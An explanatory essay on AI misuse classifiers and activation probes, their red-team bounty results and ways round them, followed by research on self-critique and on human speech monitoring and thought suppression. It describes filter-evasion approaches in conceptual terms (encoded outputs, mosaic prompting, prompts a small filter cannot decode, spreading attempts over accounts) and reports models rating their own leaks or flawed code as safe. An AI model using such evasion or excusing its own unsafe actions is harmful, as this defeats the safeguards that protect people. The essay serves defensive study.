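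A basic probe is jumpy, because one odd token can push its score over the threshold. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens before converting them to a probability:

z̄(t) = (1/16) × [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)]

Here z is the probe's score for a token, the weighted total Wᵀψ + b. Suppose 15 tokens each score −4 and one scores 8. The token scoring 8 would, on its own, give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%, so consistently moderate scores raise the probability more than a single high score does. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it doesn't have to store the last 16 scores.

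Averaging doesn't solve another problem, which comes from labels that apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because half of the examples that start that way are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position's error by

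w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(k)), summed over all positions k

In a harmful conversation, a position scoring 2 gets about 148 times the weight of one scoring −3, so the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring position, which is appropriate because a single high score can stop a reply.

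On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let roughly 1.4% succeed, nearly as good as the larger of the two separate classifiers. It did raise more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Its scores also agreed with the larger classifier's less than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which made it a useful partner. In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision then rests on both:

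final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An attack that fools only one of them still has to overcome the other's score.

OpenAI also uses two tiers in filters it described in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first tier checks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of an attempt to bypass the safeguards.

### Counting the holes

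For each version, Cunningham and colleagues counted the high-risk vulnerabilities and divided by the number of queries testers had sent. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The comparison uses their own later implementation of the 2025 design, so its figures differ from those in the original paper.

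| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Tester queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

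The classifiers' running cost has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in robustness is harder to establish from such small counts. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, compared with nearly 19 expected at the old rate. That is good evidence that the redesign helped, but it doesn't show that the final system is safer than the two before it.

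The tests also changed for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers sample questions with the marking schemes, replaced half of the target questions, and paid more for universal attacks. Better-prepared attackers should find more vulnerabilities, so the comparison may understate the progress. Ranking the systems by time to discovery gives a different order. The only universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average.

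No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all the questions from the two-stage system. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Given that footnote, the result is better evidence of what bounty hunters can do in that time than of whether such a jailbreak exists.

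Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the filter refuses 500 of every million exchanges. If ten of the million were real attacks and the filter caught them all, the other 490 refusals would be false alarms. Even when a filter for rare dangers is very accurate, most of the people it stops will be innocent, and a biology student is more likely to be wrongly stopped than someone asking for a dinner recipe.

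### The case that filtering cannot work

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic censorship, which judges text by its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which judges it by its form. They argue that semantic censorship of a model's output is impossible if the model follows instructions well enough. A user can ask for the reply in a code that only the user knows how to reverse. A filter that has only the encoded text cannot determine its meaning, because the same string could mean something harmless under another code.

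Glukhov and colleagues also argue that judging meaning can be an undecidable problem, one that no computer program can solve correctly in every case. For instance, if the output is a program, no general method can determine from its code everything it will do. Even a filter that judged every reply perfectly could fail against what they call mosaic prompting, in which the user combines several permissible answers into something impermissible. They conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it.

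Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove that there can be language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, although the model can act on them. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The danger is greatest when the filter has much less computing power than the model, as small filters do, because an attacker can then encode a prompt in a way that the model can decode but the filter can't. They conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model.

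These arguments show that some attack will always exist under their assumptions, but not how hard it is to find or how useful its results would be. The encoding argument assumes a model that can write in code without losing accuracy, and Claude Opus 4 lost a good deal of accuracy under the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried. It also assumes a filter that reads only the output. An exchange classifier also reads the instructions for the code, unless the attacker hides those too. A linear probe reads the model's internal state, so the conclusion about filters outside the model doesn't directly apply to it. The mosaic prompting argument is harder to answer, because no single exchange is harmful by itself. But the attacker must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and Anthropic most wants to stop people who lack that knowledge.

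For many purposes it is enough to make an attack slow and unreliable. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. They base the 60% on their most successful tester. In the harshest version, where a partial answer ruins the whole attempt, the chance of completing N steps is

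P(success) = 0.6^N

If an attacker has a 60% chance of success at each step, the chance of completing ten steps is about 0.6%, and the chance of completing twenty is less than 0.004%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. If the attacker could make three independent attempts at every step and recognise a good answer, the chance per step would rise to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of completing ten steps to about 52%. The protection therefore depends largely on the attacker's inability to tell good answers from bad. It is much weaker against an expert, and also weaker in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming, where the attacker can run the code.

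### Filters on the most capable models

Anthropic has since relied on filters to release a model that it considers dangerous without them. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer some requests, including ones about cybersecurity. In the launch announcement, Anthropic describes the filters as deliberately cautious and says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could be up to a hundred times the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, although a session can contain many queries and the new filters cover more subjects. A false alarm is also less of a problem for the user, who still gets an answer.

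Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way round the filters. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the filters before the launch and found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said it suspected that no model could currently resist jailbreaks perfectly.

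Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to James (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the government withdrew its order after tests confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing. A bypass matters to the extent that it gives people something they couldn't get elsewhere, so the comparison with weaker models is more informative than a count of jailbreaks.

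The filters have also blocked harmless requests. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, which cut the number of blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The safeguards still blocked work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. By then, requests that Fable 5 couldn't answer went to a newer fallback model, Claude Opus 5. In its explanation of the biology safeguards, Anthropic defends its earlier caution by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

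In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by CyberScoop. Because the required standard rises with a model's abilities, a filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one.

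### An inner monitor and a persistent opponent

A classifier that reads only text is like an editor checking someone else's letter. The probe, which reads the model's activations, is closer to a person's own sense that they are about to say something they shouldn't, and Anthropic compares it to gut intuition. To write a disguised account of how to make a poison, a model probably has to represent the poison somewhere in its activations, even if the word never appears in the reply. This persistence would help the defender, and Anthropic says that attackers find these internal states much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. The comparison with intuition is limited, because a person's unease can change what they say next, while the probe's score doesn't affect which words the model picks.

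People also rarely face an opponent who can vary an attack thousands of times and keep whatever works. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries 100 variations has a 63% chance of at least one success, even though a 1% failure rate would look excellent in a person.

Someone who has turned down 50 versions of the same request will be suspicious of the next, but a classifier that scores each conversation separately has no record of the earlier attempts. The operator can watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filter, as Anthropic suggested after its public challenge, but an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts.

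## Checking one's own words: covert editing of speech and self-critique by models

People have to check their own words, and they do some of the checking before they speak, which psychologists call covert editing. The speaker forms a phrase, finds something wrong with it and says something else. This is the closest human counterpart to generate-then-suppress. Language models can also check their own drafts, using the same weights that produced them, whereas a streaming filter checks text that another program wrote.

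### Slips that people almost make

Covert editing is hard to study because, when it succeeds, listeners hear no error. In 1982 the psychologists Michael Motley, Carl Camden and Bernard Baars published experiments that addressed this by inducing slips of the tongue. Participants silently read a series of word pairs and, on a cue, said one of them aloud. The earlier pairs began with the same two consonants in the same order, and the cued pair reversed them. After reading "duck bill" and "dart board", for instance, people sometimes say "darn bore" when the screen shows "barn door".

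For some of the cued pairs, the slip would have been obscene. Swapping the first sounds of "tool kits" gives "cool tits", while "tool carts" gives the harmless "cool tarts". Participants made fewer of the obscene slips, but this could also mean that the obscene phrase was less likely to form, not that they edited it out. Motley and his colleagues therefore measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. It was higher on taboo trials even when participants made no slip, according to the review *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*. "Tool kits" isn't embarrassing, so the arousal presumably came from the phrase they didn't say. Participants were also slower to say the correct words on these trials. Sometimes they made only half the slip and said "cool kits", which suggests that they had edited only the second word.

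According to *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, Motley attributed these findings to an automatic, subconscious process in speech production that "censors" taboo slips before they are spoken. The skin response could also mean that participants noticed the obscene phrase, much as a reader notices a pun, without ever being about to say it.

Slips are rare even when experimenters try to provoke them. In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020) gave 32 German students 152 word pairs that could turn into a taboo slip and 152 that could turn into a neutral one. The students slipped on 0.43% of the taboo pairs and 0.91% of the neutral ones, or about 21 and 44 slips in total. Scalp electrodes picked up a signal that researchers associate with conflict between responses. It was stronger for taboo pairs between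 600 and 800 milliseconds after the words appeared, though clearly so at only one of the six electrodes analysed. There was no difference after the cue to speak, which fits the idea that covert editing had finished by then.

Severens and colleagues have studied the same task twice, with mixed results. In their scalp-electrode study, as Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues point out, people made more taboo slips than neutral ones. In their brain-imaging study, the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area at the side of the frontal lobe, was more active on taboo trials. Researchers also link this area to stopping movements, so covert editing and the stop-signal task may use some of the same brain mechanisms. But activity in one area can have several causes, and results of this kind don't always replicate. *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* looked in a much larger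 group for brain activity that an earlier study had linked to avoiding nonsense-word slips, and did not find it.

People make far more errors in a different task, naming pictures that have a word printed across them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Your Language! Of Course–But How Do We Actually Do That?* summarises a study of this task by Elisah Dhooge and Robert Hartsuiker. One group of 20, under pressure to be fast, read out the word by mistake on 21% of trials with neutral words and 9% of trials with taboo words. A second group, which had to be accurate, never read out the word, but took 841 milliseconds to name a picture with a taboo word on it and 803 milliseconds with a neutral one.

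If people blocked taboo words more strongly at an early stage, they should make fewer errors and name the pictures faster, whereas if taboo words were harder to block, they should make more errors and name the pictures more slowly. Fewer errors together with slower naming suggests that the word becomes part of a planned utterance before the speaker removes it and proceeds more carefully. This inference is weakened because the error and naming-speed results come from different people under different instructions. Hansen, McMahon and de Zubicaray (2019), in *The neurobiology of taboo language processing*, also found slower naming and consider another cause, that taboo words capture attention, which would explain the delay but not the lower error rate.

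### How a speaker might notice an error

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that people monitor their speech by listening to it. In his perceptual loop theory, a planned phrase passes through the same comprehension system that the speaker uses to understand other people. If the system detects a problem, the speaker interrupts the phrase and begins planning a repair at the same time. The theory is simple because it doesn't require a separate error detector.

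Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz argued in 2011 that speakers can detect their own errors from conflict within the speech production system. Several words become active when a speaker looks for one. If "cat" is much more active than "dog", there is little conflict and the choice is probably right. If the two are almost equally active, conflict is high and an error is likely. A monitor that measures this conflict can detect a likely error without knowing which word is correct.

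Evidence from aphasia, a loss of language abilities after brain damage, favours the conflict theory. If people caught their errors through comprehension, as the perceptual loop theory holds, patients who understand speech poorly should also be poor at noticing their own mistakes. But some patients are poor at one and not the other, and Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues note that the conflict theory can explain this while the perceptual loop can't. Taboo slips are harder for the conflict theory to explain. "Cool tits" and "cool tarts" should compete with the correct phrase about equally, so speakers must also somehow detect that one would be worse to say. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues suggest that people monitor taboo words more carefully and that this adds to the conflict.

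A language model critiquing its own draft resembles Levelt's loop, because the model takes the draft back in as text and reads it. The closest equivalent to a conflict signal would be the model's uncertainty about which token to write next.

### Suppressing the expected word

The Hayling test, which the neuropsychologists Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice introduced in the 1990s, uses the meaning of a sentence to bring the unwanted word to mind, rather than the trick with consonants used in the taboo experiments. An examiner reads out sentences with the last word missing. In the first part, the person completes them sensibly. In the second, they must give a word unrelated to the sentence. For example, "She unlocked the door with her" brings "key" to mind at once, but the person has to say something like "cloud". Saying "key" is a serious error and "handle" a milder one.

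Burgess and Shallice found that people with damage to the frontal lobes took longer and more often gave the expected word or a related one. They were also less likely to use a strategy, such as naming objects in the room. Someone who has chosen "lamp" before the sentence ends has little need to suppress "key", so a good score may reflect planning as much as inhibition.

No one appears to have published results from giving the Hayling test to a language model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) comes fairly close, with a sentence-completion test for comparing models with people, but its sentences suggest no particular ending (only 5 to 15% of people choose the target word), and it measures whether seeing a word earlier makes it easier to retrieve. The Hayling test requires sentences that strongly suggest one ending and an instruction to avoid that ending. A version for models could measure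 more than the human test does, because a developer can read the probability of the expected word directly and see how far the instruction lowers it.

### Self-critique as a source of training data

The best-known use of self-critique is in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic paper. The researchers began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. The model went through four rounds of critique and rewriting for each of about 183,000 prompts, with instructions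 picked at random each time from a set of 16 principles.

Bai and colleagues used this process of critique and revision to produce training data. They paired the original prompts with the revised replies and trained another model on the pairs, so that it would write the better reply straight away. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices helped to set the rewards for further training. The process would closely resemble covert editing if it ran whenever a user sent a message, but the finished assistant doesn't critique each answer before giving it. Users see the result of earlier drafting and suppression, which is a form of refusal training.

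Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The critiques seem to have contributed little to this in large models, which did about as well when told to revise a reply without criticising it first. Small models did benefit from writing a critique. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. A model can evidently be better at writing a harmless reply than at explaining what was wrong with the harmful one, so a sensible-sounding critique is weak evidence of why the text changed.

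### Checking a draft and thinking before answering

Other methods run each time the model is used. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes one called self-examination, in which the system sends the finished reply back to the model and asks whether it contains harmful content. If the model answers yes, the user gets a fixed apology instead. According to the paper, this simple method cut successful attacks almost to zero, although attacks designed to disguise the reply are a harder test.

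*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) has the model check its text as it writes. If the model judges the text harmful, the program returns to the last point judged harmless and tries another continuation. These judgments separated harmful from harmless text sharply in two small chat models and reasonably well in a model without safety training. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) instead monitors the model's internal activations and has the model repair the reply in place. Both methods are closer to human speech than a filter that ends the reply is, since speakers who catch a slip normally correct it and carry on.

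*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks that involved harmful material from the user. Telling the models to do a safety check first reduced harmful responses in all of them, to below 5% in several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Their responses matched their safety verdicts in more than 93% of cases. The models could recognise the harm and would act on it, but often didn't check unless told to.

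OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train models to make such checks routinely. OpenAI starts with a model that writes reasoning before its answer and has had no safety training. It gives the model requests with the relevant safety rules and collects reasoning that refers to those rules. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so the model has to learn both the rules and how to apply them. A second model with access to the rules then scores the answers, and these scores guide further training. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, where the principles help produce the training data but the trained model doesn't reason about them when it answers.

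In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model, o1, decodes the message in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, recognises the code as a trick and refuses. Because it never drafts the forbidden advice, this looks more like thinking before speaking than catching a slip. o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time on tests of resisting jailbreaks and avoiding needless refusals.

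Reasoning about safety doesn't always prevent an unsafe answer. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones and sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers still came with reasoning, but internally they resembled the output of the model before safety training. Picking the answer that resembled that output least made attacks succeed 28 to 35% less often on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

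They also tried picking the answer the model was most certain of, as measured from its token probabilities. Attacks then succeeded 46 to 87% more often. A conflict monitor of the kind Nozari and her colleagues propose would work badly here, because the model was often most certain of unsafe answers.

### When models catch their own mistakes

If a model leaves an error in its own text, it may not know the right answer, or it may know and fail to use that knowledge. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words appear at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

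blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well from errors in the user's message and in its own reply, and a blind spot of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. One version of Llama 3.1, for example, reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when the user's message contained the error and 36.3% of the time when its own reply did, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 0.35.

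Across 14 models that don't write out long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Reasoning models had almost none. The difference seems to come largely from training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training examples and found that a typical example for ordinary chat models had none, while typical examples from two collections of model-written reasoning had 30 and 170. Additional training on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced the blind spot of a Llama model by 76%. The 35% above comes from the retrained version, which had started at 97% on those problems. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

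Tsui also looked inside two small models. Averaging the difference in their activations between the two versions gives a direction that represents whose turn in the conversation the error belongs to:

d = (1/N) × Σ (activations with the error in the reply − activations with the error in the user's message)

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed errors in its own replies made it correct more of them. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it must help in some other way. It remains unclear why writing a token makes an error in it harder for the model to detect, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that existing methods for improving self-correction don't answer this question.

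Tsui planted the errors, which may be easier to recognise than errors a model makes itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, mostly on their own work. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The table gives the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a faulty one. Guessing would give 0.5.

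| Whose code the model rates | Where the code appears | Chance of ranking a working fix higher |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | In a new conversation, from the user | 0.99 |
| Its own | In its previous turn | 0.92 |
| Its own | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |
| Another model's | In its own turn, as if it had written the code | 0.99 |

The ratings of bad code rose most. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw when it was part of their own earlier output. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had sent them itself. The ratings of code depended on where the code appeared in the conversation and whether the model had actually written it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

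More reasoning didn't consistently reduce this bias, although Tsui's reasoning models had almost no blind spot. The tasks differ enough to explain this. Tsui's models were still working on a problem and could change their approach, while Khullar and colleagues had models judge something they had already done. The second task is closer to a safety check on a finished draft.

### Does a critic share the writer's blind spots?

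An obvious objection to self-critique is that the critic has the same weights as the writer. If the model doesn't recognise a danger when it writes, why would it recognise the danger when it reads? The objection can be put in terms of probabilities:

P(harm gets through) = P(harmful draft) × P(critic passes it, given a harmful draft)

Suppose an attack produces a harmful draft 10% of the time and the critic misses 10% of harmful text in general. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks would succeed. If the drafts are harmful because the model fails to detect the danger, the critic might miss 80% of them, and 8% of attacks would succeed.

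The new-conversation result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection, because the same model, with the same weights, ranked code less well right after writing it than in a new conversation. In Tsui's tests with planted errors, models also failed to use knowledge they had. The weights aren't shared as completely as the objection assumes, either. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that generating harmful text and recognising it depend on largely separate weights within one model.

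The objection does hold for gaps in knowledge. Tsui also took errors that models had made in mathematics and factual questions and presented them as the user's in a new conversation. The models detected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, which is a lower bound on how many they could have detected in their own text. If a model lacks the information that two household products are dangerous together, it can give bad advice and then fail to detect the mistake when it checks its answer.

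People also miss errors in their own speech when they don't know they are errors. Someone who wrongly believes that a word is polite will feel no conflict when saying it, and won't catch it by listening to their inner speech. The participants in Motley's experiments caught obscene slips because they already knew the words were obscene. Language models are often in a similar position with harmful drafts, since they can usually recognise a dangerous recipe when they read one. A model that checks its own work is therefore better suited to catching lapses than errors caused by ignorance, for which a different model or a person with other knowledge is more useful.

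Developers can choose where to check a model's draft. A speaker has to edit a phrase while still intending to say it, but a program can move the draft to a new conversation, where nothing commits the model to it. Like an exchange classifier, the critic then needs the user's request as well as the draft, but the request may contain the argument that led the model to write the draft.

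## Suppressing thoughts in people: the white bear and Think/No-Think experiments

Keeping a thought out of mind is harder than keeping an obscene slip out of speech, because people have to remember what they are trying not to think about. Two kinds of experiment have led to opposite conclusions about whether suppressing thoughts works. In white bear experiments, people who had tried not to think of a white bear later thought about it more than people who hadn't first tried to suppress it. In Think/No-Think experiments, people who repeatedly stopped themselves from recalling a word later remembered it less well. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, observes that many clinical psychologists regard suppression as harmful, while many cognitive psychologists think it can work and even help.

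### The white bear experiments

Wegner and colleagues took the white bear from a story that the young Dostoevsky challenged his brother not to think of one. In their first experiment, 34 American students each sat alone and said whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice period, the experimenter told half of them to "try not to think of a white bear" for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one. For the next five minutes, they had to try to think of a white bear, again ringing the bell each time. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

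The table gives the average number of times that students in each group rang the bell, mentioned the bear, or did both at once.

| Group | While trying not to think of it | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the thought first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Thought of the bear first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Trying to avoid thoughts of the bear greatly reduced them in both groups. But students who began by suppressing these thoughts went on to have about a third more of them than students who began by thinking of the bear, a difference called the rebound. The students who suppressed first also rang the bell faster as the five minutes went on, whereas in every other period the ringing slowed as students tired of the subject.

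In the recordings made during suppression, many students told themselves to think of something else. They mostly avoided the bear while talking about the other topic, but the thought came back when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

Wegner and colleagues explained both results by the way people distract themselves. A student might decide to think about the light switch, run out of thoughts about it, and ask themselves what they were meant to be doing, which brings back the bear. The student also uses the light switch, the chair and the experimenter to avoid thinking about the bear, so each becomes weakly linked to it. Once the ban ends, these things remind the student of the bear.

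If this explanation is right, someone who uses a single distractor should end up with fewer reminders. In a second experiment, another group had to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. When these students were later free to think of the bear, they did so 21 times on average, compared with 34 times for students who had suppressed it without a set distractor and 15 for those who had thought of it from the start. The distractor helped less during suppression, when these students still thought of the bear about six times, not reliably fewer than the other groups.

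In the second experiment, students who suppressed the thought first, without the Volkswagen, also reported more bear thoughts during suppression than the group that started by thinking of the bear (9.2 against 4.1), so they may simply have been readier to ring the bell. They later talked about the bear for longer too, 116 seconds against 65, but that difference was only marginally significant. In both experiments, the two main groups reached the thinking task at different points in the session, so practice and tiredness could have affected them differently.

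### Why trying harder might not help

In 1994 Wegner proposed a broader explanation, called ironic process theory, in which suppressing a thought takes two mental processes. One is an effortful search for other things to think about. The other is an automatic monitor that checks for the unwanted thought and restarts the search if the thought appears. To check for the thought, the monitor has to keep it easy to bring to mind.

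A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that

share of time spent on the thought = share of time the search fails × chance that the thought fills the gap

Someone whose mind is free to wander might think about white bears 5% of the time. When a person tries to suppress the thought, the search for other thoughts might fill 95% of the time, but the monitor might make the bear the most likely thought to fill any gap, with a 40% chance. The person would then think about the bear 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, of the time, which is less than the original 5%. If the person also has to remember a long number, the search might fill only 60% of the time. The monitor needs hardly any attention and continues as before, so the share would rise to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, about three times the original 5%.

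The theory predicts the opposite effect for people who are trying to concentrate on the bear. Their monitor detects lapses in concentration, so a second task should make them think of the bear less. If suppressors think of it more than concentrators do under cognitive load, the difference may come both from suppressors thinking of it more and from concentrators thinking of it less than they would without the load.

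### Thirty-one studies together

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions by combining 83 comparisons from 31 studies. They expressed each result as Cohen's d:

d = (average for suppressors − average for concentrators) / standard deviation

A positive value means the suppressors had more of the thought, or that it came to mind more easily for them. The fourth column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen suppressor had more of the thought than a randomly chosen concentrator, assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

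| When researchers measured the thought | Comparisons | d | Chance that the suppressor had more | d after correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | 16% | −0.53 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | +0.34 | 59% | +0.52 |
| After suppression | 41 | +0.19 | 55% | −0.07 |

The large negative value in the first row is weaker evidence for suppression than it looks, because the comparison is with people trying to concentrate on the thought rather than people thinking freely.

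With a load, suppression did backfire during the attempt, as the theory predicts, but this result comes from only four studies. The five positive comparisons all used indirect measures, such as whether words related to the target slow people down in a colour-naming task, while the two negative ones used self-reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that people under-report thoughts they aren't supposed to have. Their data are also compatible with indirect measures coming out positive with or without a load, since the one comparison that used such a measure during suppression without a load gave a d of +0.99.

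Wegner and Ralph Erber varied cognitive load in a 1992 experiment. People told to suppress a thought had less of it than people told to concentrate on it when there was no load, but more of it under load. So the load probably matters. But indirect measures mostly detect how easily a thought comes to mind, and a thought can be easily accessible without being conscious.

The average rebound is small, and it may not exist. Small studies with striking results are more likely to reach publication than small studies that find nothing, which inflates the average. One way to correct for this is to fit a trend of the form

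d = a + b × (standard error)²

across the studies. The standard error is large in small studies, so a estimates what an extremely large study would find. For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.4 find an average d of 0.40, and those with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.10, then b is 2 and a is 0.08. Applied to the rebound studies, this correction gave −0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable when results vary as much as these do. The individual studies point the same way, though. The four largest samples that tested for rebound, with 87 to 144 people each, all found slightly less of the thought after suppression. Three of the four compared people with their own earlier performance, not with another group.

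Only three comparisons, from two studies with 81 people in total, tested rebound after suppression under load, and their results differ too much to support any conclusion.

Niczyporuk calculates that 46% of the rebound comparisons in this meta-analysis went in the opposite direction to the one predicted, compared with 18% in a 2001 meta-analysis. She thinks the rebound may be an artefact of selective publication, and that researchers should establish whether it is real before trying to explain it.

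### Problems with the instructions

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, argue that the white bear instructions are a poor test of mental control. The instruction "try not to think" doesn't specify a method. People could blank their minds, hum a tune, think of a pink elephant or daydream about dinner. These strategies differ in effort and probably in success. Wegner and colleagues also didn't check whether the students kept trying. Telling people to ring a bell "every time" the thought comes implies that it will come, which may lead them to expect failure.

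These criticisms are reasonable when applied to the number of bear thoughts during suppression. They explain the later rebound less convincingly, because the Volkswagen group got nearly the same instructions and had fewer bear thoughts afterwards. But that group also had a strategy, so its better result supports the complaint that the original instructions were not specific enough.

Mamat and colleagues also question the studies that add a cognitive load. A person who has to suppress a word, listen to other words and give associations to them keeps switching between tasks. Switching can interrupt suppression, make irrelevant material easier to remember, and make it harder to return to the previous task. Mamat and colleagues suggest that a load without switching might not make suppression backfire. Even if they are right, people trying to ignore a worry at work or while looking after children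 also have to switch tasks, so the effect could still be common outside the laboratory.

Another possible explanation for a rebound is that people dislike being told what not to think, and so think it as soon as they can. Wegner and colleagues doubted this, because students told to think of the bear should then have resisted that instruction too and been unusually good at avoiding the thought afterwards, but they weren't. A third explanation, which Niczyporuk also reviews, is that people may notice the bear keeps coming to mind and conclude that they must want to think about it.

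### Stopping a memory when a reminder appears

In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced a different method, the Think/No-Think task. They modelled it on tasks in which people have to stop a movement, but in their task people have to stop themselves from remembering. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) describes how it works.

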